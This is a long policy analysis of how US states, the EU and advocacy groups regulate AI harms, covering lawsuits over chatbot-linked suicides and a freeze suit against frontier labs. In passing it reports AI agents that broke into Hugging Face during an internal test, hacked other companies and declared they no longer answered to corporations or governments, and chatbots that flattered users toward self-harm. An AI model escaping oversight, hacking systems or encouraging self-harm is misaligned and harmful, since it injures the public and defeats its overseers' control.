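People harmed by AI can still use other laws, because all three statutes leave existing rights and duties intact. None of the three lets a victim sue over a violation of the statute itself. A rejected borrower can rely on the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics and requires them to give reasons for a refusal. Under the Act, an applicant whom a bad model rejected for a non-discriminatory reason is entitled only to be told that reason. The Act is also harder to enforce when nobody intended to discriminate, as is usual with a model. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority.

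California has also used general laws against a frontier AI developer. In November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office's announcement, accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit alleges a public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Both legal grounds are much older than SB 53. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

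Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices he describes. That could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million per violation. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over chatbots that they say hurt children and gave dangerous advice, according to the same story. In all these cases, a state accuses the company of promising the public more safety than it delivered. General consumer law applies whether or not a harm is catastrophic, but it usually works only after somebody has been hurt, and each case can take years.

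Some states have tried to prevent unfair decisions in advance. Colorado passed the first broad American law of this kind in 2024. As signed, it put duties on companies that build or use AI for important decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance and education. Legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026, and in December 2025 Trump singled it out for criticism in an executive order against state AI laws.

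### How the European Union divides the harms

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, deals with decisions about individuals mainly by regulating particular uses of AI. An annex lists *high-risk* uses, such as screening job applicants, scoring people's credit, deciding on public benefits and identifying suspects from their faces. Companies that sell these systems must check their data for bias, keep logs and design the systems so that people can oversee and override them. Public bodies and lenders must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using one.

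Some of these rules closely fit Osorio's case. Police may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on a face match from recorded images. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Another chapter of the Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, those that pose *systemic risk*. The Act defines this as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, with a significant impact because of their reach or because of their effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the harm to come from a single incident. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider of such a model must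 test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents.

The scheme covers all three cases. The lender's model is high-risk, and the escaped agent is a clear example of systemic risk. A single death that an AI system leads to, directly or indirectly, is a serious incident, so the chatbot's maker would have to report each of the sixty deaths that had a reasonable link to the chatbot.

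### The dispute over the Code of Practice

The Act leaves open which systemic risks a provider has to look for. The European Commission asked independent experts to write a Code of Practice to fill in the details, and almost 1,000 companies, academics and civil society groups took part. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs has a simple way to show it complies with the Act.

The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of additional risks that providers could choose to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission to object that assessing many risks to fundamental rights and democracy had suddenly become voluntary, which was not what they had agreed.

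The final Code, published in July 2025, names four risks that every signatory must always assess for its most capable models:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers

Signatories must also follow a process to identify any other systemic risks, which includes considering risks to fundamental rights. The Code gives non-discrimination as an example. But a company that concludes its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination does not have to go further. The compromise is stronger than the third draft because providers must at least consider these risks, but each provider assesses its own model.

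Both sides could find support in the Act. Its definition limits systemic risk to risks *specific* to high-impact capabilities, and discrimination is not specific to them, since older face-recognition software discriminated too. But the definition also mentions fundamental rights, and the Act's introductory text lists harmful bias and discrimination among possible systemic risks.

The case for requiring an assessment of discrimination is stronger than this argument over wording suggests. The language models in Jiafu An's résumé experiment marked Black men down. If thousands of recruiters buy products built on one such model, they all get the same bias, and a recruiter who switches products may get it again. The high-risk rules place most duties on the company that sells the hiring product, which may be unable to retrain the underlying model. Only the model's provider can fix the bias at its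 source, and the Code lets that provider decide whether the bias is systemic.

However, the provider does not know which applicants a recruiter turns down, so it could measure bias on test résumés but not in actual hiring. A required assessment would add to the duties on the seller and the employer, not replace them.

Flattery that leads vulnerable users to harm themselves is not on the compulsory list either. It is hard to describe as strategic, and it affects users one at a time. The Code mentions public mental health among the further risks to consider, and signatories must report a death within ten days of learning that their model was involved. A company might therefore have to report sixty deaths from a danger it had decided not to assess.

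### The postponed duties

The duties for high-risk uses were due to start on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027. The duties for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery now start on August 2, 2028.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the original Act gave the Commission the power to fine their providers from August 2026. In December 2026, a company in Europe that trains a very large model must assess whether the model could help someone build a weapon, while a company that sells a hiring tool has another year before the Act requires it to check the tool for bias. Other laws still protect job applicants, including EU rules against discrimination at work and the data protection law, which gives people a right to human review of many fully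 automated decisions.

The Commission chose the delay because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late, and businesses had lobbied against complying without them. These businesses far outnumbered the makers of frontier models, so there was much more resistance. The delay is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that work on catastrophe crowds out work on discrimination. It does weaken one argument for putting both kinds of harm into a single law, that the popular parts will protect the unpopular ones. The EU put them together and could still move one date without the other.

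### The safety institutes

Government institutes have narrowed their work in a similar way. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities, loss of control and effects on society, including biased output. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

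In this change, the government kept the institute's work on harms that police and intelligence agencies deal with and dropped its work on those that equality law deals with. The institute set up a team with the Home Office on criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse. People are suffering from both now, and a single case of either is far smaller in scale than a catastrophe, so the change was not simply a move from present harms to future ones.

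When an institute drops a subject, another body can take it on. The National Physical Laboratory, which had much more experience of measurement than of AI policy, ran the tests that exposed the racial gaps in Britain's police face-recognition software. But it tested a single product for a single customer. The institute was the body with early access to new frontier models, so no British public laboratory now has both that access and a remit to look for bias.

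The American AI Safety Institute belonged to NIST, whose researchers had published a well-known study of bias in face recognition. In March 2025 NIST told the institute's outside partners to drop references to AI safety and fairness from their joint research programme and to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, saying that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre would still study demonstrable risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, as well as assess foreign AI systems and defend American companies against burdensome rules abroad.

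Advocates of both agendas lost something in the American change, which dropped the word "safety" as well as "fairness" and kept only the work that overlaps with national security. People who work on loss of control also have reason to worry, because a government that wants only security work may see an uncontrollable American model as a smaller problem than a capable Chinese one.

### Whether separate laws make sense

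A frontier laboratory and a lender are equipped to address different AI harms, so each would waste time on the other's duties. The laboratory can test whether its model would help somebody make a weapon, but it never sees who was refused a loan. The lender has the decisions and repayment records that an auditor needs to compare groups, but it would not know how to test for help with weapons.

The two kinds of harm also need different disclosure rules. All three states exempt incident reports from public-records laws, because a detailed report might help someone repeat an attack. But a person turned down by a lender needs a right to see the reasons.

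Narrow laws are also easier to pass. Illinois's narrow law had bipartisan support and the backing of safety advocates and parts of the industry, including Anthropic. Colorado's much broader law met resistance before it took effect. Legislators who insist on covering every harm may therefore fail to protect anyone.

These are good reasons for not putting the lender in a frontier law, but they don't apply to the chatbot. Its maker is already a frontier developer, has the conversation logs, employs people who test models and has to publish a report with each release. A law like Colorado's wouldn't cover the harm either, because the harm isn't an unfair decision about a loan or a job. Some states have passed separate laws on children and chatbots, but many of the people who might be among the sixty are adults.

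Illinois's audits show a drawback of separating the two kinds of harm. From 2028, an independent auditor will have access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes, but its job is to check compliance with the section of the Act on catastrophic risk. If the auditor noticed that a company had no test for whether its chatbot encouraged suicidal users, the Act would not require the report to mention it. Some civil rights groups have criticised the audits for leaving out everyday harms. According to WTOP News, TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". That objection is weaker for many everyday harms, because it is easier to count how often a chatbot discourages a suicidal user in a thousand test conversations than to judge the chance of a catastrophe.

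Separating the two kinds of harm can also stop other authorities from regulating the harms a law leaves out. California's law overrides local rules only where they concern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but Illinois's law reserves all regulation of frontier models to the state. If a court reads that literally, Chicago could not require a bias test for a frontier model, even though the state law does not require one.

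One practical reason for the rule about single incidents is that separate deaths are hard to attribute. In a country where 14 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, about 14,000 of a chatbot's 100 million users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on any of them. Sixty suicides after conversations with it would not by themselves prove that it caused any of them. The cause is much clearer when an agent wipes a company's servers. A law that simply added up deaths would therefore lead to either a flood of reports or a long argument about statistics.

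The logs offer a way around this because they show whether the chatbot urged a user to seek help or helped to plan the death, and a company can search for such conversations. A reporting duty could depend on what the model did as well as on the death. The frontier laws already take this approach by listing the conduct that counts.

### Duties that could serve both agendas

Incident reporting would need the least change. In all three states, the reporting system must accept reports from the public as well as from developers. A bereaved parent could use it, but the report must explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and the state may ignore reports from the public. If legislators added a category for deaths in which the logs record the model encouraging self-harm, the same office could receive those reports on the same form. HB 4705, another bill introduced in the Illinois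 General Assembly, would move towards this by creating one system through which large frontier developers, large chatbot providers and the public could report safety incidents. It also provides for audits and whistleblower protection.

A few reports of deceptive agents could get lost among thousands about chatbots, so emergency officials would need staff who could sort them. New York and Illinois would also have to raise the fees on large developers that fund the system.

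Whistleblower protection has a similar gap. California's frontier AI law protects employees who report catastrophic risk or breaches of that law, but only if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers that a model flatters people in a mental health crisis may work on another team and have no breach of that law to report. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report something illegal, but a harmful design may be legal. The state could extend companies' existing duties, such as running an anonymous internal reporting channel and giving directors quarterly reports, to cover any serious danger to the public.

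New York may be the best place to see how well one regulator can handle both kinds of harm. The office that will run its frontier law is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers and in 2024 warned insurers against using AI in ways that unfairly discriminate. The office can make rules and may consider asking for more information than the law requires, if that serves safety and transparency.

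Legislators will get regular opportunities to reconsider the definitions. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise them each year on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and the two categories of developer, but it does not have to review the definition of "catastrophic risk". The agencies in New York and Illinois may recommend any change to their laws, and their first reports are due in 2028 and 2029.

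## How children's advocates position themselves

The main concerns of groups that campaign to protect children from AI include suicides after conversations with chatbots, which probably fall outside the frontier laws, and AI-generated sexual abuse imagery. Most of these groups want safer products, or laws that would require them. One, Heat Initiative, has also gone to court to stop the leading companies from building more capable models.

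### Chatbots and abuse images

In a December 2025 Pew Research Center report, 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they used chatbots and about 30% said they used them daily, according to *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice* (McLaughlin, 2026). ChatGPT was the most popular, at 59%.

The best-known death is that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death, defective design and failure to warn, according to MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety*. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Even if that is right, it doesn't settle the case, because a chatbot made too agreeable by training can recommend help many times and still go along with a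 user who rejects it.

Nobody has a reliable count of such deaths. Dozens of private plaintiffs are suing OpenAI, but some of those cases concern violence against other people. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations in a given week that showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate includes adults, and it measures how many people in danger talk to ChatGPT, not how many it harms.

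The figures on abuse imagery are more reliable because the Internet Watch Foundation's analysts examined each of the thousands of AI-generated videos they counted in 2025. Some victims are now suing. The law firm Lieff Cabraser represents people in the United States whose childhood photographs were turned into sexual images using Grok or apps built on Stability AI's models.

These two harms have different causes. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager is doing something its developer did not want, whereas an app that undresses a girl in a school photograph is doing what its user asked. Making the app follow instructions better would not help her. Preventing that harm requires developers to build systems that refuse such requests, or laws that stop people from selling systems that don't.

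### The states' complaints

According to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts on 14 October 2026, and all but Arizona's are Republicans. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable so that users would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people, including teenagers, to hurt themselves or others.

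The states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, saying it broke their consumer protection laws by telling the public that ChatGPT was safe. Because OpenAI's safety promises cover both harm to children and rogue agents, the states can put both into one case. Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* quotes the filings. Kansas describes agents that hacked other companies and wrote themselves new instructions declaring that they no longer answered to "corporations or governments". Montana points out that Altman has himself warned of human extinction. West Virginia lists "lost loved ones, disturbing cyberattacks, and now a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" as harms from the same conduct.

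The eight US states suing OpenAI want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. They also want courts to bar the company from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that those models are aligned with human values, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. That condition may amount to a ban, since evaluators cannot yet rule out that a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, and people disagree about which human values it should follow.

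OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other products lack, and that it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". It also said it had found nothing close to the July break-in when it reviewed other misbehaving models, according to Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). In August 2026, it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger safeguards and parental controls. The states' allegations may all date from before this version existed. But Common Sense Media, a group that rates media and technology for families, reported in October that some of the new protections don't work as intended. In its view, only adults should have access to ChatGPT until OpenAI has a version that is safe for teenagers.

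Oregon made a similar criticism when it sued in November, seeking at least $2.035 billion in damages. According to KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026), the state says the teen version failed to alert parents when a young user asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Attorney General Dan Rayfield said no specific incident in the state had prompted the suit. That makes it harder to show how many Oregonians ChatGPT harmed, though a deception claim depends less on such proof than a wrongful death claim does.

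These suits could change how products work even if they never reach a verdict. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over teenagers' addiction to social media and promised stronger safety measures on Facebook and Instagram.

### Testing before release

Some children's groups keep to children's rights and do not mention catastrophe. *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children* (2026) states this position most fully. 5Rights Foundation, a children's digital rights charity, organised the statement for a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026. Its signatories are 89 organisations, including Save the Children, Amnesty International and the Internet Watch Foundation, and 38 individuals. The headline of the charity's press release, *100 organisations call for mandatory safety testing of AI used by children*, rounds up the number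 of organisations.

The signatories make ten demands of governments. The first is *precertification*, which would require companies to show that a system affecting children is safe and respects their rights before they sell it. The signatories also want to ban chatbots that imitate people and designs that make children dependent, unless companies can show that these are safe. Other demands include an end to unlawful surveillance, effective remedies for children and parents, and a role for children in decisions about AI. The signatories list discrimination among the dangers and say it falls hardest on girls, disabled children, minorities and children in poverty.

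Precertification puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Price does for existential risk. The burden is easier to meet here because testers can measure the danger directly. If a chatbot has 3,000 test conversations with simulated suicidal teenagers and never encourages suicide, testers can be 95% confident that it would do so in no more than about 1 in 1,000 such conversations. But regulators would have to decide whether that rate is good enough. If each of the 1.2 million users in OpenAI's weekly estimate had one such conversation, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean the chatbot encouraged 1,200 people a week to kill themselves. Developers also update chatbots constantly, and OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering update within days of releasing it, so regulators would have to certify updates as well as new products.

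Precertification would also address some frontier risks, because ChatGPT is both a product that children use and a frontier system. An independent tester who could delay its release would have power that no American frontier law gives anyone. But the demand applies only to systems that companies bring to market, so it would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which were running in an internal test.

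The signatories neither mention loss of control nor reject it as a concern. They wrote before the public knew about the Hugging Face break-in, and one of them is AI Safety Asia. They are not seeking a freeze. Leanda Barrington-Leach, who runs 5Rights, drew on a consultation with more than 1,100 children in 49 countries when she said that children "aren't asking us to block AI innovation" and that they want governments to change the incentives that produce unsafe systems. The children's most common concern, at 68%, was algorithms that spread fake information.

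The meeting produced a coalition led by France, Spain and UNICEF, with support from 17 countries at its launch, according to UNICEF's *Coalition launched to advance children's rights in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026). Its members promised to turn principles into practical action, a weaker commitment than the binding laws 5Rights asked for.

### Family-protection law

The Alliance for a Better Future, which began work in the United States in March 2026, wants laws that protect families from AI companies. Its policy council includes the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, the Family Policy Alliance and American Principles Project, according to Fox News. Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, a conservative think tank, chairs the council. The Alliance planned to spend at least $10 million in 2026. Its launch video showed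 parents telling Congress that chatbots had harmed children and driven some of them towards suicide.

The Alliance mainly demands safeguards for children and legal liability for companies. It also opposes any federal law that would give AI companies an amnesty or remove state protections, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026). The Alliance launched days after the White House published a national framework on AI. The framework called for measures to protect children but did not go far enough for many child safety advocates, Mitchell (2026) reported in the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. In a poll the Alliance released, 81% of voters supported government guardrails to protect consumers and children. Few people would oppose protecting children, so the poll is weak evidence of which rules voters want.

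The Alliance gives practical reasons for concentrating on family law. Parents can already sue over defective products, and states can already enforce their consumer laws. A federal law that took away these powers would leave families with less protection than they have now, whatever else it contained.

This position conflicts with a freeze more directly than the 5Rights statement does. Tim Estes, who chairs Alliance for Better Future, wants America to win the AI race, and a ban on more capable American models would mean giving up that race. In the group's *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards*, he argues that "we cannot beat China by copying China's values" and that American AI can be the envy of the world without harming families.

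### Where the groups work together

Groups that agree on little else have joined to defend state AI laws. Common Sense Media led a coalition against a proposal in Congress to ban state AI regulation for ten years. Its partners included Fairplay, which campaigns against marketing to children, and Encode, a youth-led group that also co-sponsored California's frontier AI law. Signatories of the coalition's letter included a teachers' union, disability groups and the Center for Arizona Policy, a Christian conservative organisation. In the Institute for Family Studies' *Mr. President, It's Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy*, conservative family groups joined Common Sense Media and Encode in asking President Trump not to sign an executive order against state AI laws. He signed such an order in December 2025.

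The administration had promised to spare child-safety laws from federal preemption, but according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House Pressures Utah to Drop Kids AI Safety Bill*, it then pressed Utah legislators to abandon a Republican bill on children and AI. Groups that worry about catastrophe also have an interest in stopping preemption, because it could override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The two agendas can therefore cooperate on this without agreeing on which danger is worse.

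Some bereaved parents campaign for narrower laws. Hundreds of people signed a letter that parents sent to Congress in April 2026, according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026). A bill by Senator Josh Hawley would ban chatbots from interacting with anyone under 18 and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots expose children to sexual content. Another, by Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, would require companies to offer family accounts. Neither bill would limit how capable a model can be.

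### The suit to freeze frontier AI

Heat Initiative, known for pressing Apple to detect child abuse images, has gone furthest in linking the two agendas. On 12 November 2026 it sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The other plaintiffs were the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Alliance for Secure AI and Public Citizen, a consumer group with a much wider agenda. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the case for them.

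The suit uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Adam Raine's parents and the state's attorney general have both used the same law against OpenAI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs say that five practices are unlawful:

- having AI systems improve themselves
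- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

According to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), the plaintiffs argue that these practices violate California's policies of promoting safe frontier AI, preventing public nuisances and protecting computers from unauthorised access. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as its health or safety. The plaintiffs also rely on a California law that bars a developer from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously.

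A court can order a company to stop a nuisance before it does damage, but it needs evidence that the damage is coming. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) first cites what AI agents have already done, including the attack on Hugging Face, unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also quotes the companies' leaders. In 2015 Altman said that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", and in 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. These quotations would make it awkward for the companies to tell a judge that the danger is imaginary, but they are better evidence of what the executives believed than of how large the risk is.

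The plaintiffs face at least two legal obstacles. One is that California's legislature has already considered catastrophic risk. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but does not forbid them to build anything. Courts generally will not use the Unfair Competition Law to ban what another statute clearly permits. The plaintiffs could reply that requiring a company to publish a plan is not the same as permitting it to build a system it cannot control.

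The groups must also show that they are entitled to sue. A private plaintiff can use this law only if it has lost money or property. In 2023 the California Supreme Court ruled that an advocacy group can meet that test by spending its resources to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission. The plaintiffs say they had to divert resources from other planned work to address the dangers of advancing models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. This is a small-scale version of the distraction argument, though the groups chose to spend their resources this way. They also have a legal reason to make the claim, so it should be used cautiously as evidence.

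Heat Initiative's work on children has some legal importance because the mission requirement means the group must connect frontier AI to its existing work. None of the five practices is specific to children. Brooke Istook, the group's chief executive, made the connection in the plaintiffs' announcement, which the Orlando Advocate printed in full. She said chatbots had pushed children toward suicide and AI tools had turned their photographs into abuse imagery. The same kind of companies, she said, were now racing to build systems they might not be able to control, and if they lost control, "the protections we've spent years fighting for won't be enough".

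The plaintiffs want a judge to bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model. The order would also prohibit work on AI that keeps improving itself without human oversight, according to Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks*. As of 13 November no court had ruled and no company had filed a response.

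Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately reply, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI usually answers that rules should apply to the whole industry. That argument is weaker against a suit that names five of the largest developers, though foreign competitors could still keep developing models. When Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, the company said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. It resumed training in October, and Florida's request was still pending in mid-November. Some executives say they would welcome a slowdown. But another lawsuit accuses OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow down, so a court order might be legally safer for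 them than an agreement among themselves.

### Why the link appeals to some advocates

The simplest reason is that the same companies are involved in both. OpenAI makes both the chatbot in the Raine case and the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Someone who thinks OpenAI misled parents about the chatbot has a reason to doubt its assurances about the agents. This reasoning works less well for abuse imagery. Elon Musk's AI business, which owns Grok, is among the defendants, but Stability AI is not, and people can make such images with small models that no frontier company controls.

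Similar company incentives also contribute to both dangers. Barrington-Leach blames unsafe products on markets that reward "speed, engagement and data extraction", and speed also worries people who fear a race to superintelligence. Both groups want companies to prove a system is safe before releasing it.

Istook's point about control is stronger than either of these. Most protections for children assume that the developer can make a model do what the law requires. A rule that a chatbot must never encourage suicide is useful only if OpenAI can train ChatGPT to follow it and can tell when it doesn't. Poor control over a model is therefore a problem for child protection long before it could cause a catastrophe. However, this mainly supports research on controlling models, which a freeze might encourage but would not itself provide.

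Children also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, since they have the longest lives ahead of them. At the superforecasters' rate of about 0.05% per decade, a child with 75 years left has about a 0.38% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, three times the risk of an adult with 25 years left. If the danger is concentrated in the next few years, both have the same chance of dying, but the child would lose three times as many years. *Parents confront a new fear*, a CNN article (Shammas, 2026), describes a mother who read warnings about extinction while walking home from her children's elementary school. The argument from children's longer lives can also count against a freeze, because children would benefit longest from any medical advances it delayed.

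Children's advocates are used to representing people who cannot vote and rarely sue for themselves. Victims of a future catastrophe are in a similar position, so advocates may see representing them as a natural extension of their work.

### What could go wrong

The proposals differ in what they would change, and none of them does everything.

| Proposal | Chatbots that children use now | More capable models | Agents inside a company |
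|---|---|---|---|
| 5Rights' precertification | Companies must prove they are safe for children | The same proof, if they affect children | No effect before sale |
| Hawley's bill | Under-18s lose access | Under-18s have no access | No effect |
| The eight states' suits | OpenAI must change ChatGPT | OpenAI may not build self-improving models without proof of alignment | The same bar on self-improving models |
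| The freeze suit | No direct effect | Five companies may not build or deploy them | Existing agents can continue |

Even if the freeze suit succeeded completely, ChatGPT could still have the same conversations with teenagers, and apps could still undress children in photographs. The freeze could also delay some improvements, because newer models sometimes behave better. For example, successive versions of Anthropic's models in 2026 became much less likely to break out of a test environment. A company can make an existing model safer without making it more capable, but both improvements often arrive in the same release, so a judge would have to decide which releases to allow.

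The plaintiffs are also seeking only a court order, not compensation for families. Private plaintiffs cannot win damages under the Unfair Competition Law. The Raines are seeking damages through their other claims, and Oregon is seeking them on behalf of its residents.

Child harms could end up being used to win sympathy for a different cause. The headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks but not children. Reporters may also put catastrophic risks first, since Coxon's warning about extinction got far more coverage than the break-in. Heat Initiative joined the coalition by choice, and its leader says she wants to protect children's "entire future". Parents who supported it because of abuse imagery can reasonably ask how much staff time now goes to campaigning for the freeze, and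 whether that work has helped remove any images.

Losing could also hurt other cases. If a California appeals court rejected the freeze and narrowed the Unfair Competition Law, its ruling would bind the trial court that hears the Raines' case. The Raines would still have their claims for wrongful death and defective design, but other children's groups would have a weaker law to use against chatbots.

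## How civil rights, disability, labour and digital rights groups position themselves

Groups that defend civil rights, workers and digital freedoms work mostly on harms AI already causes. When warnings of extinction filled the news in September 2026, some of these groups' best-known figures called the warnings self-serving. Others accepted the warnings with conditions, and several unions had already formed alliances with the people issuing them.

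### The regulatory-capture argument

Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades*, makes the best-known case for rejecting the warnings. She left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the limits of large language models, and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. On 1 October 2026, two days after AI executives signed voluntary safety standards at the White House, she told an interviewer that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture" (Democracy Now!, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, 2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends the rules, or the officials who enforce them, to its own benefit.

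With the intermediate steps filled in, her argument is roughly as follows. People can already sue a company whose chatbot gives dangerous advice or whose software discriminates. If the company's leaders persuade the public that AI is "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" rather than faulty and unreliable, lawmakers will think that ordinary law doesn't fit. They will want something new and ask the companies what it should be, because few other people understand the most advanced systems, and the companies will recommend policing themselves.

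Timnit Gebru said on a podcast in November that AI executives' "coded message" is that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does (Duran, 2026, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*). She linked the louder warnings of 2026 to the defence contracts that OpenAI and Anthropic want and to the companies' plans to sell shares to the public.

Good evidence supports the part about self-regulation. According to the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, Sam Altman told Congress that regulation was "essential" and fifteen months later was lobbying against a minor safety provision. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* that OpenAI was also lobbying to weaken the EU's AI Act while Altman supported regulation in public. The White House standards contain no means of enforcement.

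Anthropic fits the argument less well. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed the White House standards, but in 2025 he publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws (Fortune, 2025), and the company backed the Illinois law that will subject it to yearly audits. In September 2026 he told CNN that he was uneasy about a few private companies controlling frontier AI, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. The company's support for the Illinois law is stronger evidence than that remark, because the audits will cost it money.

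Critics on the right use the same phrase for a different scheme, in which the companies want strict rules because a large company can afford to comply and a start-up can't. Townhall's *What's Really Behind the Call to Regulate AI* (2026) argues that "three guys in a garage cannot" pay for a building full of lawyers. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of exaggerating an AI cyberattack to get legislators to restrict openly released models. Meta had released its own models openly. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, also calls the warnings regulatory capture.

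This version predicts laws that burden small firms heavily, but the heaviest duties in the state frontier laws fall only on the largest developers. The prediction would fit better with a federal licence that every developer needed, or a ban on releasing powerful models openly. Gebru and the Townhall columnist agree that the companies want protection from lawsuits. If so, the warnings have been a poor way to get it, because Montana and the groups suing to freeze frontier AI have both quoted executives' warnings in court.

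Gebru's claim about share sales is hard to test. She says the companies raised the alarm because they were planning to sell shares, and also that they are now using it as an excuse not to hold the sales. If her theory fits whether or not the sales happen, neither outcome is evidence for it. She also recalls asking Elon Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI and not climate change, and he replied that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. That was long before OpenAI or Anthropic had shares to sell, so a share sale might explain why executives are repeating the warning more loudly now, but it cannot explain where the warning came from.

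### Whether it explains the people who resigned

The argument that warnings about catastrophic AI risk are marketing is hardest to apply to people who gave something up. In a discussion broadcast by TPT, a public television station, the journalist Amrith Ramkumar pointed out that Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic, so he did not necessarily stand to gain from the regulations the company wanted. Coxon also accused his former employers of gambling with people's lives, an accusation that a marketing campaign would be unlikely to include.

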